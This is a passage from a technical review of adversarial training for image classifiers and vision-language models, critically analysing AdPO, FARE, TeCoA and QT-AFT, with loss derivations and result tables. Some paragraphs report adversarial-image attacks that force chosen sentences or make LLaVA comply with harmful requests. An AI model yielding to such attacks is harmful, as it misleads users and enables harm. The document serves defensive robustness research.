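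Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently developed a very similar method, robust self-training, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They also trained an ordinary classifier first and used it to label the extra images. But they then trained with the TRADES loss, which used the assigned class as the target only for the clean image.

Both teams removed the human labels from part of a dataset and compared the results with those from training on all the labels. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

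| | Human labels | Images without labels | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | With model labels added | With human labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The attacks and bounds differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Model labels provide 94%, 91% and 96% of the improvement that human labels would have given. Uesato and colleagues claim more than 95% for both of their rows, but their percentages match the ratio of final accuracies rather than the share of the improvement. Two independent teams got similar results, which is good evidence that adversarial training needs far more images than it needs human labels.

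These results are weaker evidence for training a model on its own labels, because a separate network labelled the extra images. In Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, that network was also more accurate on clean images than the finished robust model (96.0% against 89.7%). Results were mostly worse when the teams used only the current model's predictions. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues gained 12.9 points this way, compared with 21.7 for their combined method, although on SVHN the current model's targets and the separate labeller's performed about equally well. Carmon and colleagues found that virtual adversarial training, adapted for robustness, added little to fully supervised training and fell 3 to 6 points short of robust self-training. One likely reason is that a consistency penalty doesn't indicate which class an image belongs to, while a fixed labeller supplies a usually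 correct class for every extra image.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of robust self-training that relies more on fixed targets. For each unlabelled image, it compares the prediction of the model in training on the attacked image with the prediction of the fixed ordinary classifier. TRADES would instead compare it with the same model's prediction on the original image.

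### Images from another source

For a harder test, both teams took all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images and added unlabelled ones from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its makers gathered by web search without human checking. The two sources were related, since CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection. Both teams also used classifiers to select images that resembled CIFAR-10's ten classes.

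Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images without human labels and raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, against 55.4% for TRADES under their strongest attack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. With the same extra images and only 8,000 of the human labels, their method still beat robust training on all 50,000. A control model trained on the extra images and their assigned classes, but without adversarial training, scored 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack, so the assigned labels improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

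Uesato and colleagues' results are weaker than they first appear. Their headline score of 56.30% under the strongest attack, up from 52.58% for TRADES, came from a network about three times as deep. At the same depth, 200,000 extra images brought the score to 53.35%, a gain of 0.77 points. Under the weaker attack that most earlier papers had used, the gain was 5.07 points. Carmon and colleagues' 7-point gain might also shrink under a stronger attack.

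Adding more images did not always help. Uesato and colleagues' score dropped to 48.99% with 500,000 images, which they attributed to a larger share of irrelevant pictures. In their experiment with 4,000 labels, adding unlabelled images from the web collection gave 48.6%. This was about 5.5 points lower than with the same number of unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, but 16.2 points higher than with TRADES on the labelled images alone.

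### Wrong labels

Uesato and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. They kept 4,000 correctly labelled images and introduced errors into the labels of 16,000 others. With random errors, robust accuracy hardly changed up to an error rate of 20% and fell by less than 10 points at 50%. With more realistic errors, produced by training the labeller on fewer images, accuracy was roughly flat between error rates of 7% and 23%. At 48%, the method still beat training on the 4,000 labelled images alone by 6.3 points. In ordinary training without attacks, each extra point of this kind of label error lowered accuracy by about 0.78 points.

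Both teams analysed a simplified model that helps to explain this tolerance. Each image is a vector $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$, where the class *y* is +1 or −1 and μ is the pattern that separates the classes. The classifier is the average of $\tilde{y}x$ over the unlabelled images, where $\tilde{y}$ is the assigned class. If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, this average is

$$(1-2e)\,\mu + \text{averaged noise}$$

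If 30% of the labels are wrong, they cancel some of the right ones and shrink the signal to 0.4μ. The signal still points in the right direction, and more images reduce the noise. Irrelevant images do more harm than wrong labels. Carmon and colleagues show that if only half the images are relevant, the classifier needs about four times as many in total.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) qualifies this. On a simple two-class task, errors under attack rose sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while errors on clean images rose much more slowly. This is the reverse of what Uesato and colleagues found. Memorisation may explain the difference, because the harm appeared when the network was flexible enough to fit the wrong labels exactly. Stopping training early reduced both the memorisation and the vulnerability. A few wrong labels may therefore be harmless until the model stops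 averaging over them and memorises each one.

### A label for a different image

Adversarial training gives an altered image the label of the clean original, but a label that was correct for the original may no longer fit. Suppose an attack blurs the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so that the right distribution for the altered picture is 80% cat and 20% dog. The assigned label is still 100% cat. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this gap as label noise that adversarial training itself creates, and uses it to explain robust overfitting, in which further training makes a model better on attacked training images but worse on new attacked images.

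Using the model's own prediction for the clean image as the label replaces a single class with a distribution, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the right probability of "cat" for the altered image is 80%, so that a single-class label is off by 20 points. If the model gives the clean image a 90% probability of being a cat, the error falls to 10 points. But if the model is 99% sure, as classifiers often are, the error is still 19 points, and if it is only 60% sure, the target is 20 points too low. The clean prediction is also the same for every alteration of the image, while the right distribution depends on what the attack changed. The model's prediction for the altered image would respond to the alteration, but the attack has corrupted that prediction. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* proposes labels made from corrected ("rectified") model probabilities, and reports that they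 reduce robust overfitting.

This kind of noise probably matters less for vision-language models attacked with perturbations of 2/255. People would describe the clean and altered photographs the same way, so there is little reason to soften the label.

### From one class to a whole caption

The argument about target mismatch depends on people and models wording captions differently, which cannot happen with class labels. A person and a model that both recognise a horse give the same class label. Replacing a human label with a model's can only keep it the same or change the class, so it is unsurprising that human labels did slightly better in every row of the table. The classifier experiments show that model labels can be almost as good as human ones when human labels are scarce, but they could not have shown the advantage that Liu and colleagues claim for a model's own captions.

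The consistency penalty is easier to apply to vision-language models because it only compares two predictions. For captions, though, the difference between the predictions must be estimated from samples rather than summed over ten classes.

This tolerance for wrong labels is harder to carry over to captions. A CIFAR-10 image has only nine possible wrong classes, and many similar images with correct labels can offset one wrong label. A caption can be wrong about an object, a colour, a number or a position while the rest is right. If it mentions ten details and each is independently right 95% of the time, about 40% of captions contain at least one mistake, though only 5% of the details are wrong. Neither figure corresponds to an error rate in Uesato and colleagues' test. The mistakes also may not cancel out, because a model that tends to add a rider to every horse will do so across the whole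 training set, leaving no correctly labelled pictures to offset the error. One mistake may also lead to another in the same caption, as when the model adds a rider and then describes the rider's hat.

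## How does AdPO train a model on its own captions, and what do its results show?

AdPO trains an image encoder to favour the model's caption for a clean photograph over its caption for the attacked version. Liu and colleagues report large gains in robustness with almost no loss of performance on clean images. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the method works than that its labels reduce distribution shift.

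### From one photograph to two captions

The training photographs come from ImageNet, without its class names. For each photograph *x*, a ten-step search looks for a change of at most 2/255 that moves the encoder's features as far as possible from the original ones:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

φ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_{\mathrm{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. FARE trains its encoder by minimising this distance, while AdPO uses it only to build the attack. The formula contains no caption or class name, so the attack cannot leak a human label.

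Liu and colleagues generate the captions with a small model, which they built by joining CLIP's encoder to OpenELM-450M-Instruct, a language model with 450 million parameters. They give it 18 prompts, which range from "What is the content of the image?" to "Describe the relationships between the objects in the picture." They use its answer for the clean photograph as the preferred caption $y_w$ and its answer for the attacked photograph as the rejected caption $y_l$, without checking whether either is true.

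Training adjusts only the encoder. After two passes through the images, Liu and colleagues move the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much larger model whose language model took no part in the training. This reduces the computation needed and prevents the method from overfitting to the model used for testing.

The captions are therefore self-generated only for the small model, and for LLaVA they are closer to another model's labels. LLaVA's wording comes mostly from its own language model, which AdPO doesn't change, so the source of the captions can affect LLaVA only through the image features. The small model also writes worse captions, with a CIDEr score of 90.3 on clean COCO images before adversarial training, compared with 115.5 for LLaVA.

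### The two losses

The first part of AdPO's loss is DPO with a different image for each caption. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, this preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}})}\right)\right]$$

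The first loss rewards the model for making the clean caption more probable given the clean image, and the adversarial caption less probable given the adversarial image. It doesn't directly reward the model for making the correct caption more probable given the adversarial image. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason for adding a second loss. The other reason is that earlier work found that preference training on images and text can teach a model to prefer some texts over others regardless of the image.

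The added caption loss trains the model to give the clean caption for the adversarial image. With $p_t$ as the probability that the model gives the caption's token *t* on that image, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cap}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t\right]$$

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the first $p_t$ as a fixed number. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cap}}$, with λ set to 1.

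(The paper also prints a form of the caption loss that multiplies by the probability of the whole caption. That is presumably a slip. If each of 50 tokens had a probability of 0.8, the multiplier would be about 0.000014, and the loss would teach almost nothing.)

### Comparing captions of different images

DPO's derivation starts from a reward for each answer,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

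where *Z*(*x*) is a normalising factor that depends on the input but not on the answer. When both answers respond to the same input, the *Z* terms cancel, which is fortunate because computing *Z* would require a sum over every possible answer. In AdPO the inputs differ, so the difference in rewards should include $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x_{\mathrm{adv}})$. The preference loss leaves this out.

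One could define the reward without *Z*. The loss would then compare rewards for different images as if they were on the same scale, though nothing in the training ensures this. It could still be useful, but DPO's theoretical justification would no longer apply, so it would have to be judged by how its gradient changes the model.

Let *s* be the expression inside σ. For one pair of captions, the gradient is

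$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big], \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-s)$$

At the start of training *s* is zero, so with β at 0.1 the weight *w* is 0.05.

Liu and colleagues say that the model receives no update if the preferred and rejected captions are indistinguishable. This is true in ordinary DPO, where the two gradients are then identical and cancel, but in AdPO the gradients are computed on different images and need not cancel. Suppose the attack fails and the model writes "A herd of horses grazing in a field" for both the clean and adversarial images. The preference loss makes that caption more probable on the clean image and less probable on the adversarial one, where it was also correct.

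This push can get stronger as the model recovers. Suppose the attack still works on the frozen reference model, which gives the correct caption a probability of $e^{-40}$, while the trained model gives it $e^{-10}$. If the clean prediction has not changed, *s* is 0.1 × (0 − 30), or −3. The model's improved resistance to the attack has then raised the preference loss from 0.69 at the start of training to 3.05, and *w* from 0.05 to 0.095.

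When the two captions are identical, the caption loss raises each token's log-probability with a strength of $p_t$, while the preference loss lowers it with a strength of *w*. The caption loss is therefore stronger for any token with a probability above 0.05, or above 0.095 in the second example. Most tokens will exceed these thresholds, since the model has just written them for this image.

That assumes a sum over tokens, as in the formula, but training software often averages instead. For a 50-token caption, averaging would limit the caption loss to a strength of 0.02 per token, and the preference loss would be stronger on every token.

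### Rejecting a wrong caption

If the attack succeeds, the rejected caption is wrong and lowering its probability is reasonable. How much this helps depends on how the software picks words. In the earlier example, the adversarial prediction was 0.1 for "dog", 0.1 for "puppy" and 0.8 for "cat", and the clean model gave the highest probability to "dog". Greedy decoding writes "cat" every time. The preference loss then lowers the probability of "cat" and raises "dog" and "puppy" equally, because it carries no information about which was right.

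With random sampling, the model writes "cat" 80% of the time and each of the other words 10% of the time, and the loss rejects whichever word came up. If *w* were constant, these pushes would average to exactly zero, for the same reason that a model's own sampled captions add no push on a clean image. But *w* is slightly larger for captions that training has made more probable than they were under the reference model. For small *s* and freshly sampled captions, what remains is

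$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}\big] \approx \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)\Big]$$

Lowering the first divergence usefully keeps the model close to the original on clean images. Lowering the second moves it towards the original model's output on the adversarial image, the error that training is supposed to remove. Both effects are weak because β²/4 is only 0.0025. On this analysis, the preference loss alone should do little for robustness if the captions are sampled randomly, but could do more if they are decoded greedily.

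Liu and colleagues tested different values of λ on Flickr30k, another collection of photographs with human captions. These tests are relevant here because at λ = 0 only the preference loss remains. Clean scores hardly changed with λ, while scores under attack rose to their best at around λ = 1. The paper gives no number for λ = 0, but in its plot the λ axis starts at 0 and the scale for scores under attack runs from 32 to 40. If the curve also starts at λ = 0, training with the preference loss alone gave a score of roughly 32 or more, compared with 1.6 for the original encoder and 38.6 for the full method. Most of the robustness would then come from the preference loss. That result would be more consistent with greedy captions than with sampled ones.

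In the April 2025 preprint, however, Liu and colleagues wrote that the preference loss does not significantly improve robustness. They also contradicted themselves about λ, writing that robustness rises with λ when they described the method, but that it falls as λ increases when they discussed the experiments.

### The words that the attack suppresses most

Multiplying each token's loss by its probability changes which words the model learns from. Without the multiplier, the gradient for the target word's score has size $1 - p$. With it, the size is $p(1 - p)$:

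| Probability of the target word under attack | Push without the weighting | Push with the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A word whose probability the attack has lowered to 0.01 has a hundredth of its former effect on training. That is less than the effect of a word at 0.9, which hardly needs training.

Xie and colleagues tested this weighting on text-only models, and Liu and colleagues use it to limit overfitting. The argument that a low probability may signal a doubtful or arbitrary label is weak here, because the model wrote the caption itself while looking at the clean image and so gave most of the words a reasonable probability. If a word's probability is 0.01 on the adversarial image, the attack is the likely cause. The weighting therefore shrinks the attack term where that term is largest, which is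 hard to reconcile with the idea that AdPO concentrates training on the attack.

The weighted version nevertheless scored better than the unweighted one. Perhaps few words fall to a probability as low as 0.01, because the model predicts each word from the correct words before it. "Horses" may still be fairly likely after "A herd of", even on an attacked image. A word's weight also grows as its probability rises, so a word that has little weight at first can still recover later. Or the unweighted loss may force large changes to the encoder to correct a few badly suppressed words, and damage other features in the process. Liu and colleagues suggest something close to this last explanation, that the unweighted loss harms generalisation, but they do not test it separately.

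### Results on LLaVA

Liu and colleagues tested the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 randomly chosen images. They attacked the whole model, using 100 steps to push its output away from the human answers. On COCO, they ran the attack against each of an image's five human captions in turn and stopped when the CIDEr score fell below 10. They had trained the encoder only against attacks on its features, so the test shows that its robustness carries over to a different kind of attack.

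VQAv2 is a collection of questions about photographs, scored by agreement with human answers. The column headings give the bound on the attack.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
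| AdvSimplex | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 38.4 | 26.1 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

AdvSimplex, a 2025 method for making CLIP robust, was the strongest method compared with AdPO on VQAv2 under attack. At 2/255, AdPO beat it by 13.9 points and FARE by 17.4. On clean COCO images, AdPO scored 0.2 points below the original encoder, and FARE scored 5.6 below. All these scores are based on comparisons with human answers, so a model could not score well just by repeating its own earlier mistakes.

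With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2 points. The leads under attack are much larger, but the 0.9-point difference between AdPO and the original encoder on clean VQAv2 images is too small to interpret.

AdPO and its baselines may also have been tested on different images. The original encoder's scores on COCO match, to the decimal, those that Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024. Liu and colleagues either used the same images and attack or copied the older figures. Malik and colleagues, who include AdPO among their baselines, took more care over this. They retrained FARE and a related method, Sim-CLIP, at the image resolution of the CLIP encoder in their comparison, and warn that the results may differ from the published ones.

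AdPO also outperformed FARE in other settings. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, four times the one used in training, AdPO scored 42.5 on COCO and FARE scored 25.2. At 16/255, the scores were 20.2 and 8.2. Liu and colleagues also applied both methods to three other vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL. On Qwen2.5-VL, AdPO scored 78.3 on COCO under attack, compared with 61.8 for FARE. On clean images, it scored 124.8, slightly above the original model's 124.3.

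AdPO lowered clean accuracy on VQAv2 from 69.5% to 65.2% in the small model that wrote the captions, but LLaVA lost only 0.9 points with the new encoder. This result is harder to explain because, if anything, one would expect the model that took part in the training to lose less.

### Targeted attacks and hallucinations

Liu and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to produce five chosen sentences, such as "An earthquake is about to happen", on 20 images each. With a bound of 4/255 and 10,000 steps, the attack succeeded in all 100 cases against the original encoder, 3 against FARE and none against AdPO. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so this test can't show whether AdPO resists the attack better than FARE.

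The chosen target sentences had little to do with most of the pictures, which made the attack harder. Liu and colleagues found that AdPO is particularly vulnerable when the target sentence is close to a correct caption. In one failure, the caption changed from people "walking down a busy street" to people "playing on a busy street". In another, it called a frisbee a plate. They consider such attacks more dangerous because a user is less likely to notice the error.

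They also used POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present in an image. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, was 84.5 for the original encoder, 83.7 for AdPO, 80.8 for FARE and 75.9 for TeCoA. Training on unchecked captions therefore did not noticeably increase this kind of hallucination in AdPO on clean images. Liu and colleagues do not report POPE scores under attack, where a mistake copied from a clean caption could matter more.

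In a smaller test of 40 harmful requests accompanied by an adversarial image, LLaVA complied with 8 when it used AdPO's encoder, 16 with FARE's and 25 with the original. But without an attack, it also complied with 8 using AdPO's encoder, compared with 14 using the original. Resistance to adversarial images cannot explain that difference, which may be chance with so few requests. Liu and colleagues themselves caution that the test may be too favourable.

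*AdPO* claims to be the first defence to treat adversarial training as preference optimisation. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) had combined DPO with adversarial training two months before the first version of *AdPO* appeared. That paper aimed to make vision-language models refuse harmful requests, so *AdPO*'s claim to be first holds at most for describing attacked images accurately.

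### The same kind of captions with a different loss

The two versions of *AdPO* provide an accidental experiment. Both use self-generated captions, and both report the same small model, training images, attack, learning rate, number of passes, β and λ. The stated difference is in the caption loss, which in April 2025 was ordinary cross-entropy without the probability weighting. These are the scores on LLaVA at 2/255, for encoders trained at 2/255:

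| | FARE | AdPO, April 2025 | AdPO, ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 53.6 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| Flickr30k | 29.5 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 14.7 | 16.5 | 24.2 |
| VQAv2 | 34.9 | 34.1 | 52.3 |

In April, AdPO was clearly ahead of FARE on COCO, slightly ahead on Flickr30k and TextVQA, and slightly behind on VQAv2. It later led by 17 points on VQAv2, but the model had written its own captions both times. Self-generated captions were therefore not enough to produce that lead, though they may still be necessary for it.

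The weighting may not account for the whole rise from 34.1 to 52.3, because the code, the sampling of captions or the test images may also have changed between versions. In the ICLR paper's direct comparison, the model trained with the unweighted loss scores 70.0 on clean inputs and 41.1 under attack, while the one trained with full AdPO scores 73.6 and 52.3. But 70.0 and 41.1 are also exactly what Liu and colleagues reported on VQAv2 in April for an encoder trained at 4/255. If they reused those numbers, the two models differ in training bound as well as weighting. The April encoder trained at 2/255 would be the fairer match, and it scored 71.9 and 34.1.

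The April figures also show roughly how noisy the evaluation is. One table lists the clean accuracy of what appears to be the same model as 70.0, 70.5 and 70.3, depending on which attack the robust score came from. An attack cannot affect accuracy on clean images, so the variation must come from the evaluation. Half a point is unimportant next to an 18-point gain, but it matters for smaller differences. SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, scored 30.7 under attack in April, against 32.0 to 32.6 for the other variants. The standard error is about 2 points, so this is little evidence that removing the reference model hurts robustness.

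### Has the claim about labels been tested?

No experiment in either version changes the source of the captions while keeping the rest of the method. In the main text of the ICLR paper, Liu and colleagues vary the form of DPO, the attack used for testing and λ. In the appendix, they add three comparisons with full AdPO, whose scores match those for VQAv2:

| | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
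| Direct adversarial training | 66.3 | 42.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 72.3 | 50.4 |
| Unweighted caption loss | 70.0 | 41.1 |
| AdPO | 73.6 | 52.3 |

Full fine-tuning, which trains more than the encoder, did slightly worse than AdPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the resulting encoder transfers less well to LLaVA. They don't define "direct adversarial training". If it means using the caption loss without the preference loss, it also trains on self-generated captions, so comparing it with AdPO doesn't isolate the effect of those captions. If it means training on ImageNet's class names, both the label and the loss change, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

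The comparison with FARE doesn't show whether a model's own captions work better than human labels, because neither method uses human labels. Avoiding them therefore can't explain AdPO's lead over FARE. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead to training through a language model, which may preserve finer detail than matching features does. AdPO's preference loss also trains on clean images directly, which may contribute. TeCoA does use human labels, but its loss also differs from AdPO's, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

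The claim that training concentrates on the adversarial images is also untested, since neither version measures what the gradients contain. In April, Liu and colleagues did report competitive results with half of the training data. Concentrated learning could explain that result, but so could getting more out of each photograph by using two captions and two losses.

The remaining paper that both versions cite for the claim is *Silkie*, whose experiments involve no adversarial images. For each of about 80,000 instructions, Li and colleagues drew four of their 12 models at random to write answers, so Qwen-VL-Chat, the model they trained, would have written only about one answer in twelve. Its improvement after training suggests, if anything, that a model can learn a good deal from text it did not write.

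The baseline that always preferred GPT-4V's answer is some indirect evidence that another model's text makes a poor target. It lowered the cognition score and reduced the score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test where higher is better, from 2.89 to 2.81, though it raised the MM-Vet score from 45.7 to 45.9. These changes are small, and the baseline does not isolate the effect of the text's source, because no matching run used Qwen-VL-Chat's own answers as the preferred ones.

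In the same table, however, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-VL-Chat on captions from GPT-4V gave a perception score of 1527.4, compared with 1440.5 for the model without this training. Li and colleagues took the higher figure from another paper, which may have used an earlier release of Qwen-VL-Chat, so the true gain could be smaller. Still, long captions from a stronger model should create a large target mismatch, and there is no sign that they damaged perception.

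## How do other training targets for robust vision-language models compare?

AdPO trains a model to give an attacked image the caption it gave the clean one. Other methods use a class name, the original encoder's features, a caption from another source or an answer from an existing dataset as the target. The most consistent gains come from adding captions to a self-generated target rather than replacing one with the other.

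### Class names

CLIP can classify an image without training on the classes in question, which researchers call zero-shot classification. It compares the image's features with the features of short texts such as "A photo of a horse", one for each class, and picks the closest. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, built TeCoA on this procedure. With φ as the image encoder, ψ as the text encoder and $t_k$ as the text for class *k*, the loss for an altered image of class *y* is

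$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, \psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, \psi(t_k))}}$$

TeCoA training moves the features of an attacked horse photograph towards the text for "horse" and away from the texts for all other classes. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of such defences, ordinary adversarial training breaks the match between images and texts that CLIP learnt in pre-training, and TeCoA was designed to keep it. Mao and colleagues report an average gain in robustness of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

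TeCoA lowers accuracy on clean images from outside the training classes. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoder released by Mao and colleagues on 13 such datasets. Its average accuracy under attack at 1/255 was 38.2%, compared with 0.3% for the original CLIP, but its clean accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 64.1%. They also trained a larger CLIP encoder with TeCoA at 2/255. Its clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on car models and from 79.2% to 51.8% on flower species.

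Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's poor results in LLaVA both to its fixed list of class names and to its loss, which uses only the direction of the feature vector. If training doubled the length of every vector, the cosines and the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's language model would receive features on a scale it was not trained on. This problem would remain if a model had chosen the class names, so human labels don't fully explain the poor results.

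### The original encoder's features

FARE minimises the feature distance that AdPO uses for its attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The target, the frozen encoder's features, is a self-generated label without text. The gradient with respect to the new features is twice the difference between prediction and target, which splits much as the gradient for captions did:

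$$\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x) = \big[\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\big] + \big[\phi(x) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the attack, and the second is the encoder's drift from its original state, which is zero when training starts. FARE's training signal therefore comes entirely from the attack at first, and later also pulls the encoder back towards its original state.

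The loss also limits changes on clean images. The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so the maximum is at least the clean image's distance from its target. If the loss falls to zero, the clean features match their original values.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the features also keeps their similarity to any text *t*, whether or not *t* names an ImageNet class:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

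The full theorem also allows dividing by the new vector's length if that gives a tighter bound. If the original vector has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, no cosine can change by more than 0.1, so the top class stays on top if it led by more than 0.2. This guarantee is loose because CLIP's cosines are small, averaging about 0.29 between an ImageNet photograph and its correct class name.

The theorem does not cover LLaVA directly, because FARE's loss uses a single summary vector per image, while LLaVA reads a grid of vectors from the encoder's second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found in early experiments that matching the summary vector was enough, and that matching all the vectors took more computation without helping. In one of their examples, LLaVA described a clean photograph as "Two horses standing in the snow" with the original encoder, but as "A horse standing in the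 snow" with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

On the 13 datasets outside ImageNet, the larger FARE encoder, trained at 2/255, averaged 67.0% on clean images, compared with 60.0% for TeCoA and 73.1% for the original CLIP. Under attack at 2/255, FARE and TeCoA were nearly equal, at 43.1% and 43.6% respectively. At 4/255, twice the training bound, FARE fell to 20.5% and TeCoA to 27.0%. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA was much more robust, with 62.3% against FARE's 46.1% at 2/255. Human class names carry useful information about ImageNet's classes, which FARE doesn't use, but FARE preserves more of CLIP's clean accuracy on the other datasets.

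Accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE and 26.1% with TeCoA. The source of the training target made little difference to this result. The choice of training photographs is a more likely cause of the drop.

FARE had a clearer advantage over TeCoA inside LLaVA. Under attack at 2/255, FARE's average score across COCO, Flickr30k, VQAv2 and TextVQA was 33.2, compared with 28.3 for TeCoA. But the two were about equally effective against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 15 of 40 requests using FARE's encoder and 14 using TeCoA's, compared with 24 using the original encoder.

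### Captions from another model

In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) make the main case against relying on the model's own outputs. They argue that class names are too narrow a target, but that FARE goes too far the other way by leaving out language. An attacker usually tries to weaken the match between an image and a text, and an encoder trained only against changes in its own features is not trained to resist that. Their method, QT-AFT, trains the encoder with detailed captions.

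No person wrote these captions, and neither did CLIP, which has no means of writing text. Waseda and colleagues had InternVL-2.5-8B, a separate vision-language model, describe each ImageNet photograph in up to 50 words. They are therefore other-model labels. QT-AFT also keeps FARE's self-generated target and adds the captions to it. For image *i* in a batch, with caption $t_i$, the loss is

$$\big\|\phi(x_i+\delta_i) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\, \psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\, \psi(t_j))/\tau}}$$

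The second term is a contrastive loss that rewards the encoder for matching the attacked image with its own caption rather than with the other captions in the batch. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones, and λ, set to 10, balances this caption term against the feature term. The attack maximises the same combined loss.

To support the argument about attacks, Waseda and colleagues measured how far each kind of attack moves an image away from different texts. A clean photograph had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with its class name and 0.313 with its caption. TeCoA's attack lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, leaving much of the similarity to the caption intact. FARE's attack gave 0.170 and 0.157, and QT-AFT's gave 0.171 and 0.091. If an attack doesn't affect how the encoder represents details such as the colour of a car or the setting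 of a scene, training against it does little to protect those details. But an attack built to move images away from captions will naturally lower caption similarity, so the argument has to be tested by measuring whether the resulting encoder is more robust.

It was, at least for the smaller of the two CLIP models they tried. All the encoders in this table were trained on ImageNet, and the last two columns are averages over 16 other datasets:

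| Training target | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names (TeCoA) | 63.3 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| Original features (FARE) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Features and class names | 58.0 | 26.9 | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Features and captions from a 2B model | 52.1 | 20.5 | 50.9 | 24.7 |
| Features and captions from an 8B model (QT-AFT) | 51.9 | 19.6 | 51.6 | 25.8 |

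Captions raised robustness outside ImageNet by 3.4 points over FARE and 2.5 points over features with class names, and also raised clean accuracy. On ImageNet, class names were much better than captions. This is again the trade-off between distraction and correction, since class names correct the encoder on the listed classes but do more damage elsewhere than broader text does.

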